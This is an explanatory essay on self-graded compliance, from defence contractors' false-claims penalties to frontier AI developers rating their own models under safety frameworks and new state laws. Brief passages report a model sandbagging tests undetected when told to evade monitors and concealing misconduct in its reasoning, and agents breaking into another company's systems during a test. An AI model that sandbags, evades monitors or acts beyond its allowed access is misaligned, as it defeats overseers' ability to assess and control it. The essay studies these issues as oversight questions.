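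The authority has to keep examining firms that don't confess, even if it expects to find nothing. If it stopped, those firms would face no penalty, and firms would stop confessing. The discount for confessing also can't be too generous. If confessing cost only $50,000, a firm that could gain $70,000 from a false score would submit one and confess afterwards.

The offer also removes uncertainty, which risk-averse firms value. A small firm might survive a guaranteed payment of $99,000 but go bankrupt if it had to pay $500,000.

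In Harford's pollution model, a heavier fine on admitted violations made the factory hide more of them. Kaplow and Shavell's rule deals with this by keeping the fine for an admitted violation low enough that hiding it brings no advantage, and by punishing those who stay silent much more heavily.

### The discount for admitting a false claim

Under the False Claims Act, a court may reduce damages from triple to no less than double if the supplier tells the government everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully. The supplier must also come forward before any legal action begins and without knowing of an investigation.

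By Kaplow and Shavell's standard, this discount is small. Leaving aside the separate civil penalties, an organisation that confesses pays at least twice the damages, while one that stays silent pays three times the damages if caught. Confessing is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds.

Settlements can be more generous. Aero Turbine, a company in Stockton, California, that repairs jet engines for the Air Force, told the government about its own security failures in two written disclosures. The company and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in 2025, including $1.15 million in restitution, under their *Settlement Agreement* with the Justice Department. The total was about 1.5 times the restitution, compared with 2 times for LOGZONE and MORSECORP. If those ratios were typical, a firm would expect to save money by confessing only if it thought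 the chance of discovery was above 76 percent.

Three settlements can't establish what is typical, because each figure was negotiated. The government also gave Aero Turbine credit for cooperating and fixing the problems, so the disclosure itself may have earned only part of the discount.

Requiring restitution makes it hard to offer a larger discount for confessing. If a supplier that confesses must repay the government's whole loss, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, confessing is cheaper than staying silent only if the penalty for being caught is more than ten times the loss. The Act sets it at three times. To follow Kaplow and Shavell's rule without raising that multiple, the government would have to let suppliers that confess keep most of the overpayment. Voters and honest competitors might object, even though most of that money would otherwise stay hidden.

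The existing discount is more attractive once several people know about the problem. After the consultant's report, MORSECORP's managers knew that their head of security had complained and now had evidence, so their chance of discovery was far above the ordinary audit rate. The Act's discount is no longer available once anyone has filed a whistleblower suit. Because such a suit stays secret for at least 60 days, a company that takes a few months to decide whether to report may lose the discount without knowing it.

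### Polluters who turned themselves in

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a firm that finds a violation through its own checks and promptly discloses and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness, or have that part cut by 75 percent. The agency also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution or routinely ask for firms' internal audit reports.

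*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention to other firms. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument that confessions save enforcement resources. The improvement also suggests that regulators had reason to scrutinise these firms less.

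However, in an earlier version of the research, from 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases and less scrutiny among facilities with clean records, but none among those with a poor history of compliance. Firms also chose whether to disclose, and a well-run factory may be more likely both to report a violation and to pollute less the following year. The policy therefore may not have caused all of the improvement.

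Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and more likely to concern a reporting requirement. Part of this difference may come from the agency's choices, since inspectors presumably spend more time looking for serious pollution than for missing forms.

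Even so, the pattern makes sense if firms consider the cost of repairs as well as the fine. A firm that admits to a missing form can fill it in the same afternoon. A firm that admits that a chimney emits too much may have to buy a new filter, even if the fine is waived. A supplier might admit that a policy document is out of date but keep quiet about an old server that would cost $200,000 to replace. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, someone who confesses pays only the reduced penalty. If confessing also commits a firm to expensive repairs, the penalty for confessing has to be lower still, or the firm needs more time to make the repairs.

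### When it is cheaper not to know

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know what they have done, but a supplier with 110 requirements to meet often has to spend money to find out whether it complies. Critics argue that heavy penalties discourage firms from checking, because an internal review can create evidence for a later case. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that polluters can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but worry about how regulators will use the results.

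Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its score is badly wrong. A consultant could determine whether it is for $10,000. If nobody checks, the government has a 5 percent chance of discovering a false score and imposing the full penalty. If the consultant finds a problem and the supplier keeps quiet, the chance of discovery and the full penalty rises to 30 percent, because more people know. The supplier could instead confess. The table gives the supplier's expected cost, assuming it chooses the cheaper of silence and confession after a bad result.

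| Full penalty | Not looking | Looking, if a confessor pays half | Looking, if a confessor pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $7,500 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The objection is right if a supplier that confesses still pays half the penalty. Doubling the penalty then widens the advantage of not looking from $47,500 to $85,000, and a supplier that looked and got a bad result would not confess, because staying silent is cheaper. But if a supplier that confesses pays nothing, doubling the penalty makes looking the cheaper choice. Heavy penalties can therefore make a firm more or less likely to examine itself, depending on how the law treats confessed errors.

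The example leaves out the cost of repairs, which is another reason not to check, and the benefit of a safer network, which is a reason to check. It also assumes that a firm faces the same penalty whether it knew about the problem or never checked. The False Claims Act comes close to that in principle because it covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but a firm that never commissioned a review leaves less evidence of either. The government would have to show that somebody had reason to suspect a problem, such as Berich's warnings at MORSECORP.

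Real cases offer only indirect evidence of how often firms avoid checking their own compliance. Aero Turbine assumed that its export controls on technical data satisfied the cybersecurity rules, and neither the company nor its owner checked, though this may have been carelessness rather than deliberate avoidance. After the MORSECORP settlement, Crowell & Moring advised contractors to consider having outside assessments done under attorney-client privilege, which can keep the findings out of a government case. A firm could use that protection to find and fix problems, or to hide the results. In both cases the firm knows what the assessor found, and an employee who also knows can report the underlying failures.

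A penalty waiver for suppliers that admit errors would also need conditions. Otherwise, a supplier could forge a score, collect payments for two years and then claim to have found an error. The EPA's policy requires firms to find a violation through systematic checks and disclose it promptly. A defence version could waive the punitive part of the penalty for suppliers that correct their scores within 30 days of an outside review, but still require them to repay the government's loss. An honest supplier with a small loss to repay would then have little to fear from a review, while one that had forged its score would still have to explain the records behind it.

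## How AI developers grade themselves

Defence suppliers score themselves against requirements written by the government, but developers of frontier AI models also write their own requirements. A developer sets out in its frontier safety framework which capabilities would be dangerous. It then tests its own models, decides which capability tier each has reached and judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for that tier.

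| | US defence supplier | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The government | The developer |
| Who runs the tests | The supplier | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| What decides the tier | A published scoring rule | The developer's judgement of the test results |
| Who can change the criteria | The government | The developer |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability tiers. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development.

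Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Google assesses its models against these levels and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written argument, though it still has capability thresholds, including one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work, and it decides for itself when it has met those goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic completed a goal to match outside hackers at finding ways around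 its protections against biological and chemical weapons. The standard for that goal came partly from outside, because Anthropic compared its automated system's findings with those of members of the public in its reward programme.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

Rating a model takes a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's framework, for example, puts a model in the Critical tier for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

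On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this tier for its forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

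OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. In the same announcement, it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The framework sets no number for "sufficiently". In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Other layers of protection should stop some of the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports some unfavourable results. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors. When instructed to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI had to weigh all of this itself. An outsider can read much of the evidence but cannot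 tell whether a refusal rate of 80 percent would also have been enough.

### Two grades with opposite temptations

AI developers have a reason to understate their capability tier because a higher tier requires more money and time, like the banks that understated the risk of their loans to save capital. But a higher grade for safeguards brings customers and the trust of governments, so developers have a reason to overstate that grade.

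OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how a possible Critical rating can burden a developer. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. This was partly due to Astra's tier, but OpenAI also wanted to secure its research computers because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The possible Critical rating led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. It estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which presumably lost it some sales.

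The temptations to underestimate a model's danger and to overestimate its safeguards reinforce each other because a framework compares the two. Suppose a framework scored both from 0 to 100 and required the safeguards to score at least as high as the danger. A model with a danger of 80 and safeguards of 60 would fail by 20 points. The developer might underestimate the danger by 10 points and overestimate the safeguards by 10, and each error could look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Both scores would then be 70, and the model would pass.

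A developer can also understate a capability without misreporting any test, by not trying very hard to draw it out. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but one who allows ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The ten-attempt test is more realistic because an attacker can usually try again, but it takes longer and may put the model in a more expensive tier.

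In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts or letting it reason in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic disclosed this itself and judged that it was unlikely to have missed much. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compared 12 developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

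Developers also have a commercial reason not to understate their models' risks. They compete to sell the most capable model, and on the day it released Astra, OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A frightening rating can help sell a model, especially to buyers who want it to find flaws in their own networks. A bank gains no similar benefit from disclosing that its loans are risky.

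### Rewriting the criteria

METR found that all 12 frameworks include a policy on updates. Developers have good reasons to want one, since they wrote their first criteria before the capabilities existed. A test can also become useless, as OpenAI suspected when Astra got a perfect score. But a developer that finds a requirement hard to meet can change it instead.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic issued seven new versions of its policy and Google issued three. OpenAI issued one, in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. These are some of the main changes, with the reasons the companies gave.

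| Date | Developer | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Cut the capability tiers to two and moved persuasion out of the framework | Clearer tiers, and other policies deal with persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the insider threats that one security standard covers | None in the summary, which calls the revision minor |
| September 2025 | Google | Sharpened the definitions of its critical levels | To reserve the strictest measures for the gravest threats |
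| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause in some cases where rivals have similar models | Competition and a lack of federal regulation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarified what it means for AI to double the pace of progress | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat of concern more closely |

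Changing the criteria does not create score inflation if the developer and a disinterested assessor both apply the new version. Suppose the pump manufacturer wrote its own security standard requiring a restore from backup every 12 months, then missed the deadline by two months. If it extended the deadline to 18 months, it would meet the standard, and any honest assessor would have to agree.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that more time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was trivial, the reason is plausible, and readers know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. But doubling the interval added much more time than the missed deadline required.

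The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, includes measures to stop people from stealing a model. The new version of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats these measures had to cover, where the earlier one had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic made this change just before it first had to meet the standard, for Claude Opus 4, which it released later that month. The timing fits a company that learned what was feasible only when it tried to put the standard into practice, but it also fits one that ran out of time. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi's analysis of the 2026 rewrite, the requirement later became stricter again.

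Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed to another promise, from 2023, that Anthropic would define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The promise's removal did not appear in the main list of versions, but it did appear in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

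### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's most criticised change to its safety policy came on 24 February 2026. In 2023, the company had promised to halt work on a model that crossed certain thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

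Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies and worked on the rewrite, explains one of their original purposes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that has declared it unsafe to train a certain model without certain protections should hurry to build them. This works only if the company expects to be bound by its declaration.

Suppose meeting a requirement costs a developer C, breaking it costs an average of p × L in penalties, as in the pump maker's case, and openly rewriting it costs R in lost trust. A developer that cares only about money will meet the requirement only if C is no larger than p × L and no larger than R. If C is $50 million and R is $20 million, the developer won't meet the requirement, however heavy the penalty for breaking it. Heavier penalties can lead it to rewrite the requirement openly instead of breaking it, but they don't improve safety.

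Honestly rewriting a commitment still has some value. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI concluded that on balance it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. People who relied on a promise can at least plan accordingly if they know it has been dropped. A careful company that paused while its rivals continued might also lose some of its influence without making the world much safer.

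GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and pointed out that Anthropic's new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Zvi objects that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. Since Anthropic can change the new policy whenever it wants, he reads it as a plan of action that depends on trust.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes a similar exception at OpenAI, which applies if a rival releases a high-risk system. Such exceptions are reasonable for one company but risky when several have them. If the least careful developer releases a dangerous model, a second can relax its safeguards to match, and a third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. Standards then fall across the industry even though no company has broken a promise.

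Some recent changes make Anthropic's grades easier to check. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, can ask for outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the thresholds that have changed since the previous report. A more direct remedy would be for developers to grade each new model under both the old and the new criteria. If a model failed the old criteria but passed the new ones, readers would know how much of the better result came from changing the criteria.

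### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also change what a requirement means without changing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the High tier for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required, which would also break the new state law.

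These safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring them for every model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

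OpenAI argues that it followed its full process. It ran proxy tests for long-range autonomy, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed with the result. It also disclosed how it had interpreted the rule.

Critics dispute both claims. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have admitted the failure or updated the framework before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped the world rankings for completing tasks on its own, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

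In April 2025, soon after the framework came out and before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rules. It listed safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for High cyber capability, at least for large-scale use inside the company, but qualified this with "probably". A careful reader with no stake in GPT-5.3-Codex therefore leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation, though the uncertainty gives the other side some support.

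OpenAI's interpretation also depended on long-range autonomy, which it could not yet measure properly. When it published the framework in 2025, it said it was still working on tests for this ability, and in February 2026 it acknowledged that it had no definitive test. If a safeguard applies only to models with an ability that the developer cannot reliably detect, a weak test lowers the developer's costs. Applying the safeguard unless the developer can rule the ability out would give the developer a reason to build a better test. OpenAI took roughly that approach with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical tier.

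California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the basis of the company's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two documents may make OpenAI's legal duties clearer, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to hold the company legally to the stricter one.

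### What outside graders measure

Several outside groups also publish grades of AI developers. The most detailed are from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes the supporting passages and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with a grade.

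The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had written down for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
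| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, where companies could copy practices that other industries have used for decades. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

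These scores rate documents, so a company that takes great care but promises little would score below one that promises everything and does nothing. A company could close most of the gap between 18 and 54 percent in a week by copying text from its competitors. It would have a reason to do so if governments or customers began to reward high scores, much as the pump maker could write a backup policy more easily than test its backups. The comparison also partly explains the low scores, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural for such a young field. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so they do not describe its current policy.

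The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. In 2023 the researchers collected the public information themselves, and ten developers averaged 37 points. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and the average for 14 developers rose to 58. In 2025 they changed many of the indicators and gathered the information themselves for companies that had not sent a report, and the average fell to 40.

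Some of the rise to 58 was real, because the index rewards disclosure and the developers' reports contained information that had not been public before. But the three editions covered different groups of companies, and the last used different criteria, so comparing them cannot show how much of the rise came from greater openness and how much from the more favourable method of self-reporting. A high score also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a company can be entirely open about an unsafe one.

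The AI Safety Index, published by the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, comes closer to grading conduct. Stelling and colleagues describe a version with 33 indicators in six domains, which covers many safety practices besides the frameworks. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The graders still depend heavily on what the companies publish and how they answer a questionnaire, so the index rates conduct mostly as the companies describe it.

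| | What it rates | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's 65 criteria | Promises in documents | Published frameworks |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Public information and developers' reports |
| AI Safety Index | Documents and conduct | Public information and companies' answers |

None of the three verifies that a developer put a model in the right capability tier. Somebody outside the company has to test the model to establish that.

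### Developers that declared a costly tier

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two versions of Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which the institute published on 1 December. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. It gave the models the goal of taking control of the network's research section and nothing else.

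| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Result | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every time | None succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in every completed run | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in every completed run | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. This closely matches OpenAI's second condition for the Critical tier, which is that a model can carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given a general goal. The test also divided the models at the same point as OpenAI's own rating three months earlier.

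The institute listed many limits to the test. The network had automated protection but no people defending it. One of Windows' standard defences was switched off for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. So the test supports the rating but doesn't confirm every part of its definition.

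The result also supports only one of OpenAI's two grades, the one for capability. The institute switched off Astra's safeguards to see what the model could do, so the result doesn't show whether those safeguards are sufficient. A developer's report of high capability is fairly credible because it goes against the developer's financial interest. An independent check matters more for its report that the safeguards are sufficient.

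Astra is not the only case. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help novices build biological weapons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts how the company went further in November 2026. On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the safety report on its newest released model that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was based on the company's rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

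An outside estimate by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, is close to the company's own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of a capability index, so its estimate is not fully independent.

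The same study shows how much the wording of a threshold can matter. Before April 2026, readers could have taken "doubling" in Anthropic's threshold to refer to the productivity of researchers. Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold easily by that reading, although people often misjudge their own productivity. The clarified version counts only the progress of the models, which put the company at 1.9 in November, just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic maintains that it always meant the progress of the models.

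Declarations like these are evidence that developers don't always understate their models' risks. They are weaker evidence of how often developers do, for two reasons. Once a model is on sale, thousands of customers and several governments can test it, so a developer that called Astra harmless would soon have been exposed. And a company about to sell shares can face lawsuits from investors if it conceals a serious risk. The temptation to understate should be strongest for models that a private company uses only internally, because neither pressure applies. Outsiders would not normally learn of a risk tier that such a company decided not to declare.

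### Why there is no figure for inflation

Nobody has measured score inflation by AI developers the way investigators have for nursing homes. The examples above show that developers have opportunity and motive to inflate their grades, and that they sometimes report against their own interest. The examples do not show how often or by how much any developer's grades are wrong.

The methods that worked elsewhere are hard to apply to AI developers. Few outside records show what a developer's unreleased models can do. Economists could compare German banks' estimates with actual defaults because some borrowers default every year, but the harms that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent are so rare that a developer with poor safeguards could go years without one. Bunching shows up only in hundreds or thousands of scores, and the leading developers make a handful of important tier decisions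 a year and do not publish them as points on a common scale.

The remaining option is for outside assessors to grade the same models again, though a small sample would limit what they could learn. If they re-graded ten models and agreed with the developer every time, the true rate of wrong grades could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. METR's review of one Anthropic risk report is a start, but one review is not enough to estimate how often grades are wrong.

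The assessors would learn most if they chose the models themselves, including some the developer has not released, and decided on their own grade before seeing the developer's. They would need to test each model twice, with its safeguards off to find its capability tier and with them on to see whether they work. They would also have to use the version of the framework in force when the developer made its decision, because a later version might have changed the thresholds.

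## Laws and audits that test AI developers' claims

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and no American law specifically prohibited developers from misreporting how well they kept them. That changed in January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a framework and follow it. According to National Law Review, they must also review it at least once a year, update it within 30 days of any material change and give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

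The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill's amendments lists an exemption for good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

Honest mistakes can go unnoticed for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the document, says that Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A developer in that position could plead good faith, but a court might still ask whether it was reasonable to miss the gap for eleven months.

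The exemption covers only a developer's statements. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that a large developer is also liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that sincerely but wrongly believes it has followed its framework may therefore be exempt from liability for saying so, but still liable for failing to comply. If the framework is unclear, as OpenAI said of its own in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

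This liability gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that the second document was necessary for flexibility and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53. They may both be right, because a company can want a strict law and still write down only what the law requires, since every further promise in that document exposes it to fines that its rivals avoid.

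The public will learn least about models that developers use only internally. Legislators removed risk assessments for internal use from the public disclosure rules, so the Office of Emergency Services receives only confidential summaries. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The state's annual incident reports won't start until January 2027 and will contain anonymised totals, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

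### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. Its fines for repeat violations also reach $3 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted audit on request, according to LegiPlex's summary.

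The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out one accepted way to do so. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to let independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

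The code carries no fines of its own, but since August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In December 2026 the publication Transformer described three main proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, Calvin criticised a leaked draft from Anthropic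 for overriding significant parts of those laws.

Enforcement has barely begun. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the office appears to have brought no public case in the law's first eleven months. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an article in Tom's Guide, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

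### What a $1 million fine can deter

California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a $1 million fine would still barely affect its finances.

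We can answer more exactly with the condition for honesty from the pump manufacturer's case, p × L ≥ G. Suppose an honest report on its safeguards would force a developer to postpone a release, at a cost of $50 million, and a false report would avoid the delay. If the falsehood is discovered only after the model has been on sale for months, the developer keeps the $50 million, so L is only the fine. The European figure in the table assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

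| Law | Highest fine | Lowest chance of discovery that deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Never deters |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, repeat violation | $3 million | Never deters |
| SB 53 before the cut, one violation | $10 million | Never deters |
| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | 2.5% |

Even if discovery were certain, a single $1 million fine could not outweigh a gain of more than $1 million. A prosecutor might count several violations, though no court has yet decided how to count them. At a 20 percent chance of discovery, it would take 250 violations, each fined the maximum, for the expected fines to equal a $50 million gain.

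A developer should expect a fine below the European maximum, because the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. The Commission also calculates fines from the previous year's revenue, which is much smaller than current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Even a tenth of the maximum would deter a developer with a 25 percent chance of being discovered.

In all these cases, p is lower than the chance that someone notices the falsehood. California's attorney general would also have to prove that the statement was materially false and overcome a claim of good faith. When a framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, almost any claim of compliance might pass as a reasonable opinion unless the developer invented test results.

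Lawsuits by investors could cost a developer far more than state penalties. Chan and Huamani reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Under US securities law, people who buy shares relying on a materially false offering document can sue for what they lose when the truth comes out. A hypothetical developer that sold $50 billion of shares at a price 1 percent too high could owe the buyers about $500 million. A 10 percent chance of discovery would then be enough to deter a lie worth $50 million.

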